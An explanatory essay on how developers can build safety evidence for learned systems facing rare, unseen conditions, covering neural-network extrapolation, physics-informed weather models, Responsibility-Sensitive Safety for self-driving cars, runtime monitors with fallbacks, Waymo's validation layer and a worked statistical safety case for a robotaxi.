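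The developer has good reason to trust the predicted stopping distance of 225 m without having tested the car at that speed. Physicists have confirmed the conservation of energy at speeds far beyond any car's, so the developer only has to estimate the friction coefficient μ, and one stop from 50 km/h is enough for that. Accuracy is still supported only where there were data, but the relevant data now include every experiment that tested the law.

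The developer has to assume that the car can brake as effectively from 200 km/h as from 50 km/h. But a stop from 200 km/h puts 16 times as much energy into the brakes, and overheated brakes lose force.

### How neural networks extrapolate

A common type of neural network extrapolates much like a straight line. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied simple networks made of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive one unchanged. Such networks can fit almost any curve within the range of their training data, but their predictions became nearly straight just outside it, where a straight line explained more than 99% of the variation in them. The networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, such as the braking law.

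If a network learned the braking curve perfectly up to 100 km/h and then extended it in a straight line at the slope it had there, it would predict a braking distance of 169 m at 200 km/h. That is still 56 m too short, and the car would hit the lorry at 100 km/h.

Xu and colleagues also proved that predictions become linear far from the training data, for two-layer networks under an idealised form of training. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, so adding units would not help. Their experiments showed the same behaviour in deeper networks. But large modern models contain other components and can fail differently. When FourCastNet was trained without strong storms, its forecasts of strong storms moved back towards the pressures in its training data instead of extending a trend in a straight line.

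Linear extrapolation works when the correct answer is linear and the training data cover enough directions. A designer can therefore help the network by giving it v² as its input instead of v. Braking distance is then a linear function of the input, and the network can correctly predict 225 m. Xu and colleagues found support for this idea in graph neural networks, which process sets of linked objects. With the right non-linear step built in, these networks could go beyond their training range when finding shortest paths and predicting the motion of bodies that pull on one another.

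This result qualifies Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge eventually holds a system back. Inside the training range, a network can learn to approximate the non-linear step on its own, so building it in may not help. A researcher who tested only within that range would conclude that the knowledge was useless, even though extrapolation depended on it. The designer still has to find the right step, which takes either knowledge of the problem or a long search.

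### What the braking law leaves out

On ice, the friction coefficient may be only 0.1, and the law then gives a stopping distance of 393 m at 100 km/h. The law is as valid on ice as on asphalt, but the car can't use it to detect ice ahead. A car that assumes a coefficient of 0.7 and brakes 56 m before an obstacle on ice will hit it at about 93 km/h.

The car therefore needs another way to estimate friction, such as a learned model that uses camera images and temperature readings. This is easier than learning stopping distances for every combination of speed and surface, since the model has to estimate only one number. The law then gives the stopping distance, even at speeds missing from the training data. But the friction estimate may be badly wrong on surfaces that were rare in that data, such as ice, and an estimate of twice the true value halves the predicted distance.

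### Penalties, exact constraints and hybrids

Designers can build a law into a learned model more or less strictly. The loosest way is to add a penalty during training, so that the program minimises

(error on the data) + λ · (average squared violation of the law),

where λ sets how much the law counts. In the braking example, the penalty could be the squared difference between the distance predicted at 2v and four times the distance predicted at v. Calculating it requires no measured stops, so the developer can apply it at 200 km/h. But the finished model carries no guarantee. Training trades the penalty off against other errors, and the model may violate the law at speeds where the developer never applied the penalty.

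A stricter way is to design the network so that it can't violate the law. Suppose a model tracks the water in each cell of a closed grid. The total can drift if the model predicts each cell's new amount directly, but if it predicts the flow across each boundary, whatever leaves one cell enters the next, and the total stays the same for any input. This guarantee extends to conditions unlike the training data, but it covers only the total, so the model could still predict the flood in the wrong valley.

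In a hybrid model, a conventional solver calculates part of each change from known equations, and a neural network supplies the rest. The solver follows its equations even in unusual conditions, apart from numerical error. The combined forecast may still be wrong, because the network can add a bad correction to a good calculation.

There is little evidence on whether penalties and exact constraints help models handle extremes. Sun and colleagues wrote in 2025 that constraints such as conservation laws had shown promise in toy models and idealised systems, but nobody had demonstrated their value in state-of-the-art weather models. They also checked whether a missing physical law could explain FourCastNet's failure on strong cyclones.

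### Wind and pressure in a cyclone

Above the layer of air nearest the ground, the winds of a tropical cyclone circle its centre in approximate balance. The difference in pressure pulls the air inwards, while the centrifugal force and the Coriolis force, which comes from the Earth's rotation, push it outwards. This gradient-wind balance is

g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV,

where Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, r the distance from the centre, V the wind speed and f the strength of the Coriolis effect at that latitude.

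Sun and colleagues found that Category 5 storms in the ERA5 data satisfied the balance at every distance from the centre. FourCastNet's forecasts violated it within about 200 km of the centre, with no clear difference between the model trained on all the data and the one trained without strong storms. Only the first model forecast the intensity of these storms fairly well, so the missing balance can't by itself explain why the second failed. Sun and colleagues conclude that it failed mainly because its training data contained no comparably strong storms, and they doubt that enforcing the balance would have helped. They add that a penalty for violating the balance might make other parts of the forecast worse.

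Enforcing the equation might not help, because weak and strong storms both satisfy it. At latitude 20° and 50 km from the centre, a wind of 30 metres per second balances a pressure surface that rises 2 m per kilometre, and a wind of 70 metres per second balances one that rises about 10 m per kilometre. A model could satisfy the equation perfectly and still predict the weaker storm when the stronger one was coming. To predict intensity, a model needs the laws that govern how a storm changes, such as those that determine how much heat condensing water releases.

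Learned models pick up some of this physics from data. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Hakim and Masanam in which the AI model Pangu-Weather responded to idealised disturbances much as theory predicts. But a developer can't assume that a model has learned a particular law, or that it will follow that law in a storm stronger than any in its training data.

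### Why physical forecasts can reach a record

HRES, the numerical forecast that Zhang and colleagues compared with AI models on record-breaking weather, starts from the present state of the air and calculates how it will move and warm. Air that sinks a kilometre without exchanging heat with its surroundings warms by about 10°C, whether or not this sets a record, so past extremes do not limit what HRES can forecast.

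But the equations cover only part of the forecast. HRES divides the atmosphere into cells roughly 10 km wide, and many clouds and turbulent gusts are much smaller. Modellers represent their effects with simplified formulas, called parameterisations, and adjust the constants until the results match observations. Those formulas are partly fitted to past weather, so they may be wrong in conditions unlike it. Chen and colleagues link such simplifications, together with gaps in scientific understanding, to persistent errors in climate models' simulations of temperature, rainfall and jet streams.

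The approximations matter most near the ground, where people experience the heat, so a physical model may extrapolate large-scale winds well and still get surface temperatures wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that HRES slightly underestimated heat and wind records, though much less than the AI models did. ECMWF's numerical ensemble has a larger bias, and Wessel and colleagues report that heat records occurred 48% more often than it predicted three days ahead. They note that its parameterisations constrain its surface forecasts, while AI models can adapt more freely. This probably helps explain how AI ensembles could beat it on record heat.

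### NeuralGCM

NeuralGCM, which Hakim and Agrawal used to search for a storm like Sandy, is a hybrid model in which a neural network replaces the hand-tuned parameterisations.

Chen and colleagues tested how NeuralGCM behaves in a climate absent from its training data. They raised the sea surface temperature everywhere by 1, 2, 3 or 4°C, running 20 one-year simulations for each increase and also 36-year simulations at 2 and 4°C. In most regions, sea temperatures rarely vary by more than 2°C from year to year, so they count increases of 3 and 4°C as out of distribution. NeuralGCM's average temperature and rainfall responded much as they do in conventional climate models, but its results differed from those models' in the upper atmosphere.

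This is encouraging evidence that a hybrid can stay plausible outside its training data. Earlier work was less favourable. According to Chen and colleagues, NeuralGCM's developers ran each case only once and found reasonable responses at 1 and 2°C of warming but divergence from physical expectations at 4°C. The newer test compares one model with others, because nobody has observed an ocean that warm. It also covers only average climate, and a model can get the average right while misjudging the worst storms.

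The version Chen and colleagues tested has cells about 310 km wide at the equator. A hurricane's strongest winds usually lie within a few tens of kilometres of its centre, so the solver can't represent them. The equations govern the winds that steer the storm, but the model has to approximate whatever happens inside a cell.

Chen and colleagues also kept the global average surface pressure fixed to make the simulation more stable. This in effect fixes the total mass of the air. The constraint is exact, but it hardly restricts individual storms. A storm with a radius of 300 km covers about 0.06% of the Earth's surface. An error of 50 hPa across the whole storm would change the global average by less than 0.03 hPa, and tiny changes elsewhere could offset that.

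*Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025) tested NeuralGCM on the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, with moderately good results. Forecasts made two, four and six days ahead captured the very high temperatures, but one made ten days ahead missed them. In a 40-year simulation of the region, the hottest temperatures were slightly too low.

Wessel and colleagues also evaluated NeuralGCM, but only on temperatures about 1.5 km above sea level, because the forecasts available to them didn't include temperatures near the ground. That comparison can't show how well a hybrid predicts the record heat that people experience. Sun and colleagues warn against assuming that hybrids can handle gray swans without rigorous testing.

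### A safe distance for cars

No equations predict what people will do on the road, but engineers can write rules for what a car should be prepared for. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a set of such rules at Mobileye, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They wanted to avoid relying on accident counts, because they estimated that showing a car causes at most one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving.

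RSS doesn't promise that a car will never crash, because a car with traffic on all sides can't stop the others from hitting it. Instead, it is meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash. Its rules formalise ordinary duties such as not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is poor. For a car that follows another, the minimum safe distance is

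d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at rate a during that time and then brakes at rate b, the weakest braking it can count on. The front car brakes at no more than B. The third term is the braking law again, with b in place of μg.

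If the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car must respond within time ρ and brake at rate b or harder. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the one in front, as long as the assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalised RSS in the theorem prover KeYmaera X and proved that it prevents collisions along the direction of travel. These proofs also apply to situations that no car has ever met, provided they satisfy the assumptions.

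How much the assumptions matter is clear from Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, an analysis that Intel, then Mobileye's owner, funded. They calculated safe distances for two cars travelling at 90 km/h, with a response time of half a second. In this selection from their results, 1 g is 9.81 metres per second squared:

| Braking the rear car can count on | Front car brakes at up to 1 g | No limit on the front car's braking |
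|---|---|---|
| 0.6 g | 41 m | 72 m |
| 0.3 g | 100 m | 132 m |
| 0.1 g | 338 m | 370 m |
| 0.05 g | 695 m | 727 m |

Allowing for a front car that stops instantly adds only 32 m to the required gap, while allowing for ice, which can cut the rear car's braking from 0.6 g to 0.05 g, adds more than 650 m. In this example, uncertainty about the road therefore increases the gap far more than uncertainty about the driver ahead. A car that always left 700 m would be provably safe under a wider range of conditions, but nobody would tolerate it on a summer motorway.

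### When the assumptions fail

Koopman and colleagues list events that would violate the proof's assumptions. A boulder could fall in front of the leading car and stop it faster than any brakes could. Another vehicle could spill its cargo and make the road slippery, or the leading car could swerve to reveal a much slower one. In snow, the leading car might brake on cleared tyre tracks while the car behind, slightly to the side, slides on ice. Several are the kind of rare event that driving data lack, and the proof doesn't cover them either.

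Hills can make the formula useless. With a friction coefficient of 0.1, a car on a 10% downhill slope can't slow down because gravity pulls it forwards as strongly as friction holds it back, so no following distance is long enough.

Koopman and colleagues also found a gap in the original formula. Suppose both cars are doing 90 km/h, and the rear car can brake at 1 g but the front car at only 0.3 g. The original formula gives a safe distance of zero, because the rear car would stop well behind the front one. But the rear car takes half a second to respond, and it can hit the front car in that time. The corrected distance is 1.4 m. The original proof was correct, but it assumed that the front car could brake harder than the rear one.

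They handle varying conditions by dividing driving into many narrow situations, such as a flat dry motorway or a hill with patches of ice, and proving a safe distance for each. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has identified its situation correctly, so engineers can concentrate their testing on that question. But a car that mistakes ice for wet asphalt will use a safe distance proved for the wrong conditions, and showing that such mistakes are extremely rare again requires enough data to measure a very low error rate.

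Perception creates the same difficulty. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claim that about 100,000 hours of recordings would be enough to validate a car's sensing to their standard of one death per billion hours. Their estimate depends on redundant subsystems detecting objects independently. Testers can't establish that independence at such low failure rates, as Butler and Finelli argued about redundant programs, and fog or glare may blind several sensors at once.

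### People, adversaries and software

The parts of RSS that concern other drivers are social conventions. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argues that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly want regulators to set the limits on how hard a car should expect others to brake. A regulator can decide who is to blame when a driver exceeds such a limit, but can't guarantee that drivers will stay within it.

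Physics restricts what people can do, but a car that allowed for everything physically possible would be impractical. Koopman and colleagues observe that if cars treated every parked vehicle as hiding a child about to run out, there would be gridlock all day. They suggest slowing down when a child is more likely to appear, for example after a ball rolls into the road. At 20 km/h on dry asphalt, a car needs only a little over 2 m to brake. But deciding when a child is likely to appear requires knowledge of how children behave, which physical laws don't provide.

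Human behaviour can also depend on whether nearby cars are automated, while tyre friction does not. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that people may drive more aggressively around automated cars. An adversary would go further and search for situations that violate the designers' assumptions, so the past frequency of such situations is a poor guide to their future frequency.

Software follows exact rules set by its code, and engineers can sometimes prove that a program behaves correctly. *Slow Down, Move Over* turned its verified model into Python code using steps that preserve the safety proof. But that proof covers only one program. Changing a single character can completely change how a program behaves, unlike a slight change in a car's weight, which barely affects its braking.

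Language models combine these difficulties because people write the prompts, some of them hostile, and a very large program produces the replies. No known law relates the wording of a prompt to the danger of the reply the way the braking law relates speed to stopping distance. Jones and colleagues fitted a straight line to their riskiest queries, but it is only a statistical pattern and can fail when a new kind of prompt appears.

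## Assembling the safety argument

Tests, simulations and physical laws each cover part of the risk. A developer seeking approval for a learned system must combine them in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. People disagree about how much weight that argument should give to the success of scaled learning in other tasks.

### The bitter lesson and safety evidence

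Those who would extend Sutton's lesson to safety can point out that general methods beat hand-built models of chess strategy and the human vocal tract, even though the experts who built them had good reasons to trust their designs. General methods may also beat hand-built traffic models, and a proof that relies on a poor traffic model doesn't ensure safety. Learned models have also started to do better on some rare events. For example, AI ensembles forecast record heat better than ECMWF's numerical ensemble did. If this continues, a regulator who required hand-built models would get worse predictions.

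But in all of Sutton's examples, researchers could quickly see which method was better. A few thousand words of test speech are enough to show that a speech recogniser gets 4% of words wrong instead of 5%, which is 20% fewer errors. Kalra and Paddock calculate that it takes about 11 billion miles of driving to show that a car's death rate is 20% below the human rate, so a developer whose model is wrong about fatal crashes may not find out until people have died.

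In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) argues that prediction and safety assurance have different objectives. A model trained on past data may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility. An engineer needs to know how worse visibility would affect a particular car, which is a question about causes. If most human drivers slow down in fog, their crash records will understate the danger to a car that keeps its speed.

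The record of scaled learning is good evidence about which model will predict better, but weak evidence that any model is safe enough. This doesn't by itself favour hand-built models, because an engineer's rule about how pedestrians behave gets no more correction from rare events than a network does. The physical law of braking deserves more trust than either because physicists have tested it thoroughly in other settings.

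Scale could still help produce safety evidence where a machine can check each answer immediately. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training AI systems to search for proofs, and note that checking a proof takes only a few hundred lines of human-written code. Such a system gets feedback on every attempt, so Sutton's lesson probably applies to it. But no program can check whether a world model includes every way a child might enter the road.

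### World models that overestimate the danger

Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model not only to cover all relevant effects but also, where feasible, to overestimate the range of what could happen. In their formal definition, the model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, instead of a single one. If M is a set of candidate models, the developer can claim that

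P_real(harm) ≤ the highest P_m(harm) for any model m in M.

The claim holds if the real world behaves like one of the models in M, and nobody has to know which one.

Suppose the developer's best estimate is that one pedestrian in a million steps out too late for a passing car to stop. The data are scarce, so M includes every rate up to one in 100,000. To keep the same guarantee, the car must be a tenth as likely to kill a pedestrian who steps out, so it must pass people more slowly. If M includes every rate up to certainty, the car must be able to stop for each pedestrian it passes, and it will drive very slowly on any busy street.

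Adding models to M can only raise the highest probability of harm or leave it unchanged, so extra caution either reduces usefulness or has no effect on it. If M is large enough, no plan passes the verifier. Even stopping may fail verification, because another driver could run into the stationary car. Dalrymple and colleagues reserve level 5, the top of their scale, for specifications that hold in every possible world. They think this standard might suit a system's sensors, but not social behaviour.

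A wide error bound also has to extend toward the more severe outcomes. A developer could train several models on the same data and use the most pessimistic prediction, but this would have failed for Hurricane Lee, because every forecast from the FourCastNet models trained without strong storms underestimated its strength. Forecasters could instead subtract a large margin from every predicted pressure. That might have covered Lee, but they would then warn of a violent hurricane whenever a moderate one approached. They would also have to base the margin on physics or on storms elsewhere, because they could not estimate its size from the training data.

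### The shortage of data in formal models

Critics of guaranteed safe AI object that formal models of the physical world face the same shortage of data as learned ones. Engineers used formal methods to check software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021, but this could rule out only design errors in the software, and a landing can fail in many other ways. Because a proof is about symbols, proving something about the landing itself would have required an accurate model of the atmosphere, the hardware and the ground, as well as measurements of their state on the day. Rare conditions, such as the friction on an icy bridge, are as hard to measure for a formal model as for a neural network.

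The critics' most difficult examples come from biology. Dalrymple and colleagues propose having a machine screen orders for synthetic DNA and reject sequences that could be used to make a pathogen. The critics reply that predicting how a new virus would affect people would require simulating a human body, and that a leading simulation in 2022 covered only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

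Supporters answer that the screening program could reject every sequence that codes for a protein capable of getting a virus into a human cell, without having to predict an illness. This conservative world model would also block some useful gene therapies. Someone would still have to know which proteins can get a virus into a cell, and data on unusual ones may be scarce. A stricter machine would make only sequences that a safety board had already approved. It would require far less knowledge of biology, but researchers would have to wait for approval of anything new.

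Dalrymple and colleagues reply more broadly that guarantees hold relative to stated assumptions. They point out that developers in other safety-critical industries have to list the assumptions behind their risk estimates, and regulators can then challenge them. Testers can't easily examine the claim "This car is safe", but they know what to measure if the claim is "This car won't hit the one in front if friction stays above 0.3 and the other car brakes at no more than 1 g".

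The critique therefore works against an unconditional guarantee, but conditional ones can still be useful. The missing data haven't gone away, though:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm and the assumptions hold) + P(the assumptions fail).

A proof can reduce the first term to zero, but the second is the probability of conditions that the developer has rarely or never observed. If that probability is one in 10,000, the proof can't support a claim that the probability of failure is any lower, unless the system has some protection for when the assumptions fail.

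### Monitoring and fallback

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a design for a self-driving car in which a monitor checks during the drive whether the main system's assumptions still hold. If they are about to fail, a backup system takes over, with fewer safety rules and a world model that assumes less about the surroundings. For example, the main system might rely on visible lane markings and predictable traffic, while the backup assumes only that the brakes work and that the road just ahead is as the sensors show it. The backup is necessary because a moving car can't simply switch off its controller.

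With a monitor and a fallback, the probability that the assumptions fail splits into two smaller risks:

- the monitor misses the failure;
- the monitor notices, but the fallback doesn't prevent harm.

The fallback can also make the proof easier. The main planner may choose any move that leaves the fallback able to stop the car safely, so the verifier has to check only a moment or two ahead instead of proving that the whole trip will be safe.

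Dalrymple and colleagues likewise suggest approving a system for a limited time and then verifying it again. Shorter periods don't by themselves reduce the total error. If the world model is wrong in one step in a million, a ten-step period has at least a 99.999% probability of being safe, but over 100,000 such periods in a row the guarantee falls to 37%. Repeated checks help only if new observations reveal that an assumption has failed.

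A conditional guarantee needs a monitor to check that its conditions hold. Some critics say that a system with a real guarantee would not need one, which is a fair complaint about the word "guaranteed". A more serious problem is that the monitor has to recognise rare conditions, and if it is a learned model, it has the same shortage of examples as the system it monitors.

A monitor can partly avoid this by checking the car's predictions against its measurements instead of looking for particular hazards. If the car predicted a clear road a second ago and now measures something solid there, its world model was wrong, whatever the object is. This check may come too late for a hazard that appears just before the crash. Detection is also not enough, because the system must work out what a change in conditions means for safe operation, as Zou notes. The Waymo car that detected floodwater and drove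 on did not do this.

Fallbacks can also fail, particularly when many systems need them at once, as when Waymo's cars needed remote confirmation during the San Francisco power cut. A chatbot has an easier fallback, since it can refuse to answer, but its monitor still has to recognise a dangerous request in a form nobody has used before.

### Waymo and end-to-end driving

Waymo uses a system of this general kind. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, explains why in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026). He agrees with much of the bitter lesson. He recommends fewer and larger models, and wants data rather than "brittle human priors" to determine what matters. He says the older approach, with separate modules for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights, cannot be maintained at scale.

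But he rejects a pure end-to-end system because it is hard to understand how such a system makes decisions. So Waymo's cars have a separate validation layer. It checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision.

Thirumalai was blunter in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. He said that for a service as large as Waymo's, pure end-to-end systems "are not able to meet our safety bar". He did not quantify the bar or say how far an end-to-end system had fallen short, in either the post or the interview, so outsiders can't check the claim.

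Waymo also has a commercial interest in making this argument. Thirumalai told Axios that the company published the post to counter the idea that AI offers a shortcut to safe self-driving. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants regulators and the industry to adopt would favour a company with more than 15 years of testing behind it. Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as rivals developing end-to-end systems.

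Those developers say that their networks are capable of humanlike reasoning, which would help in scenes unlike any in the training data. If they are right, better models and more data could also get newer companies onto the road sooner. There is also a technical argument for using a single network, which can keep any detail that turns out to be useful. In a modular system, each module passes on only the information that engineers thought to include. If the perception module reports only a pedestrian's position and speed, for example, the planner can't learn to be more careful when she is looking at her phone.

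Waymo accepts much of this argument. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose parts exchange learned signals and train together end to end. The model also produces an explicit description of objects and road features, which other software can check. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether a car needs that description and a separate check on its plans.

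The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in four cities. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer crashes with injuries, according to Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026). This independently supports Waymo's claims about common kinds of crash. But because the comparison was with human drivers, it doesn't show how much the validation layer contributed or how an end-to-end system would have performed.

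It is also unclear how independent the validation layer is. The layer itself uses AI, and Waymo says this kind of checking relies on the main model's explicit description. If the model fails to detect a pedestrian, the planner and the validation layer might both miss her. Waymo's driving model, its simulator and the "Critic" that evaluates its driving also share one foundation model. Wang and colleagues warn that shared data and representations can make several components fail together, and that an evaluator's evidence is only as good as its independence from the system it evaluates.

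As with redundant programs, a small overlap in failures can greatly increase the risk. Suppose the layer normally misses one dangerous path in 1,000. If 1% of the planner's dangerous paths come from objects that neither the planner nor the layer detects, the layer will miss about 11 times as many dangerous paths.

### A worked safety case

A hypothetical robotaxi company has a record of 10 million encounters, meaning anything the car has to respond to. Its analysts have sorted them into kinds, and 400 kinds occurred exactly once. The company wants to claim that fewer than one encounter in 100 million ends in serious harm. At one encounter per mile, that limit is close to the death rate for human driving.

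The record contains no example of a kind that the cars haven't met, but it can show how common such kinds are. Take one encounter out of the record at random. The chance that its kind appears nowhere else in the record is

400 / 10,000,000 = 4 in 100,000.

Predicting the next encounter on the road from the record is almost the same as predicting the removed encounter from the rest, so the chance that the next one will be of an unseen kind is also about 4 in 100,000, or one in 25,000. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. It is fairly precise here, with a standard error of about 7% if another 200 kinds occurred exactly twice.

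The total risk per encounter is

(risk from known kinds) + (chance of an unseen kind) × (chance of harm in it).

Even if the known kinds contributed nothing, the chance of harm in an unseen kind would have to stay below

(1 in 100 million) / (4 in 100,000) = 1 in 4,000.

If the known kinds used up half the target, the limit would be 1 in 8,000.

The number 400 depends on several choices, including how broadly analysts define each kind. If they merged horses, deer and cattle into "large animal", fewer kinds would have occurred only once, and the estimated chance of an unseen kind would fall. But the merged kind would cover more varied cases, so the company would need evidence that a car that copes with deer also copes with horses.

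Events that come in bursts can also distort the count. The San Francisco power cut produced thousands of encounters with dead traffic lights in a day, so counting each one would make a citywide power cut look very familiar. The company should count the whole power cut as one event. Analysts should also search the raw recordings for hazards the car never detected, because those would be missing from its log. The estimate applies only while conditions stay the same, so the company needs a new count for each new city.

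### Finding evidence for 1 in 4,000

The obvious evidence is how the cars have coped with new situations so far. By the rule of three, supporting a limit of 1 in 4,000 takes 12,000 such situations without harm:

| Evidence, if no harm occurs | New situations tested | Limit it supports at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| First meetings in the last million encounters | About 40 | 1 in 13 |
| Model retrained without the 400 kinds, then tested on them | 400 | 1 in 133 |
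| Further driving | 12,000 | 1 in 4,000 |

The retraining test is the most informative use of the existing record, because the 400 kinds are the best available stand-ins for kinds that nobody has seen. But its result is 30 times too weak. Closing that gap with further driving would take at least 300 million encounters, since only one in 25,000 is of a new kind. That many encounters without harm would support the original target directly.

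Splitting the risk into known and unseen kinds doesn't reduce the amount of driving needed. The retraining test supports an upper limit of 3/400 on the chance of harm in an encounter of an unseen kind. Multiplying this by the share of encounters that are of unseen kinds, 400/10,000,000, gives a limit of 3 in 10 million. The rule of three gives the same limit directly from 10 million encounters without harm.

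Restricting the service doesn't provide enough evidence either. Suppose 300 of the 400 kinds occurred in heavy rain, and the company loses little mileage by no longer driving in it. Unseen kinds now make up only one encounter in 100,000, and the limit on harm loosens to 1 in 1,000. But only 100 kinds remain for the retraining test, so the test supports a limit of only 1 in 33, again 30 times too weak. The service is probably safer, but the company can't show from its record that the service is safe enough.

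The missing factor of 30 has to come from evidence outside the driving record. A monitor and a fallback make it possible to use some. Suppose that:

- at most 1 in 20 unseen situations would cause harm if the car drove on normally;
- the monitor misses at most 1 in 400 of those dangerous situations;
- the fallback fails in at most 1 in 400 of the ones the monitor catches.

Harm then occurs in at most

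(1/20 × 1/400) + (1/20 × 1/400) = 1 in 4,000

unseen situations, even if every miss by the monitor leads to harm.

The driving record can support the first figure. If analysts judge 12 of the 400 situations dangerous in this sense, the upper limit on the share of dangerous situations is just under 1 in 20 at 95% confidence.

The company could also support the fallback figure with track tests. If the fallback is to brake in a straight line, the car does the same thing whatever the hazard. The braking law predicts how far it will travel, and 1,200 successful stops, spread over the relevant speeds and surfaces, would support a failure rate below 1 in 400. The company would need separate evidence on whether stopping is safe, because a car that stops on a motorway to protect a pedestrian may endanger its passengers.

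The claim about the monitor is much harder to support, because its miss rate has to hold specifically for dangerous situations. A monitor could flag 388 harmless oddities and still miss every dangerous one. The record contains only 12 dangerous cases, and even if the monitor caught all 12, its true miss rate could be as high as 22%. The monitor also has to be fast, because a car at 50 km/h travels 28 m in two seconds. Waymo reports that its vision-language models help with scenes far outside the training data but are too slow for real-time control.

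The company could collect more evidence by giving the monitor a simpler task, such as using lidar to detect anything solid in the car's path without identifying it. Engineers can put 1,200 different objects on a track, from mattresses to stuffed animals, and count how many the monitor misses. Zero misses would support a miss rate below 1 in 400 for objects like those. The safety case has to state the assumption that solid hazards on the road are no harder to detect than the ones on the track. A regulator could challenge that assumption by choosing the objects.

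These lidar tests don't cover hazards such as black ice or a washed-out road. If even one of the 400 situations was dangerous but involved no solid object, such hazards make up roughly 1 in 400 unseen situations, which is ten times the limit for all harm. The company would need a different defence against them, such as a friction sensor or a rule against driving in freezing weather, and would have to test it separately.

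Uncertainty also grows as the case gains parts. The argument uses four estimates, including the chance of an unseen kind. If the company is 95% confident in each, its confidence that all four hold could be as low as 80%. To reach 95% for the whole case, it would need about 1,750 clean trials each for the monitor and the fallback, instead of 1,200, and stricter limits on the other two estimates. It would also have to show that the known kinds add almost nothing to the risk, which 10 million encounters alone can't establish. Simulation could help show this if the company can bound how much the simulator understates real failures.
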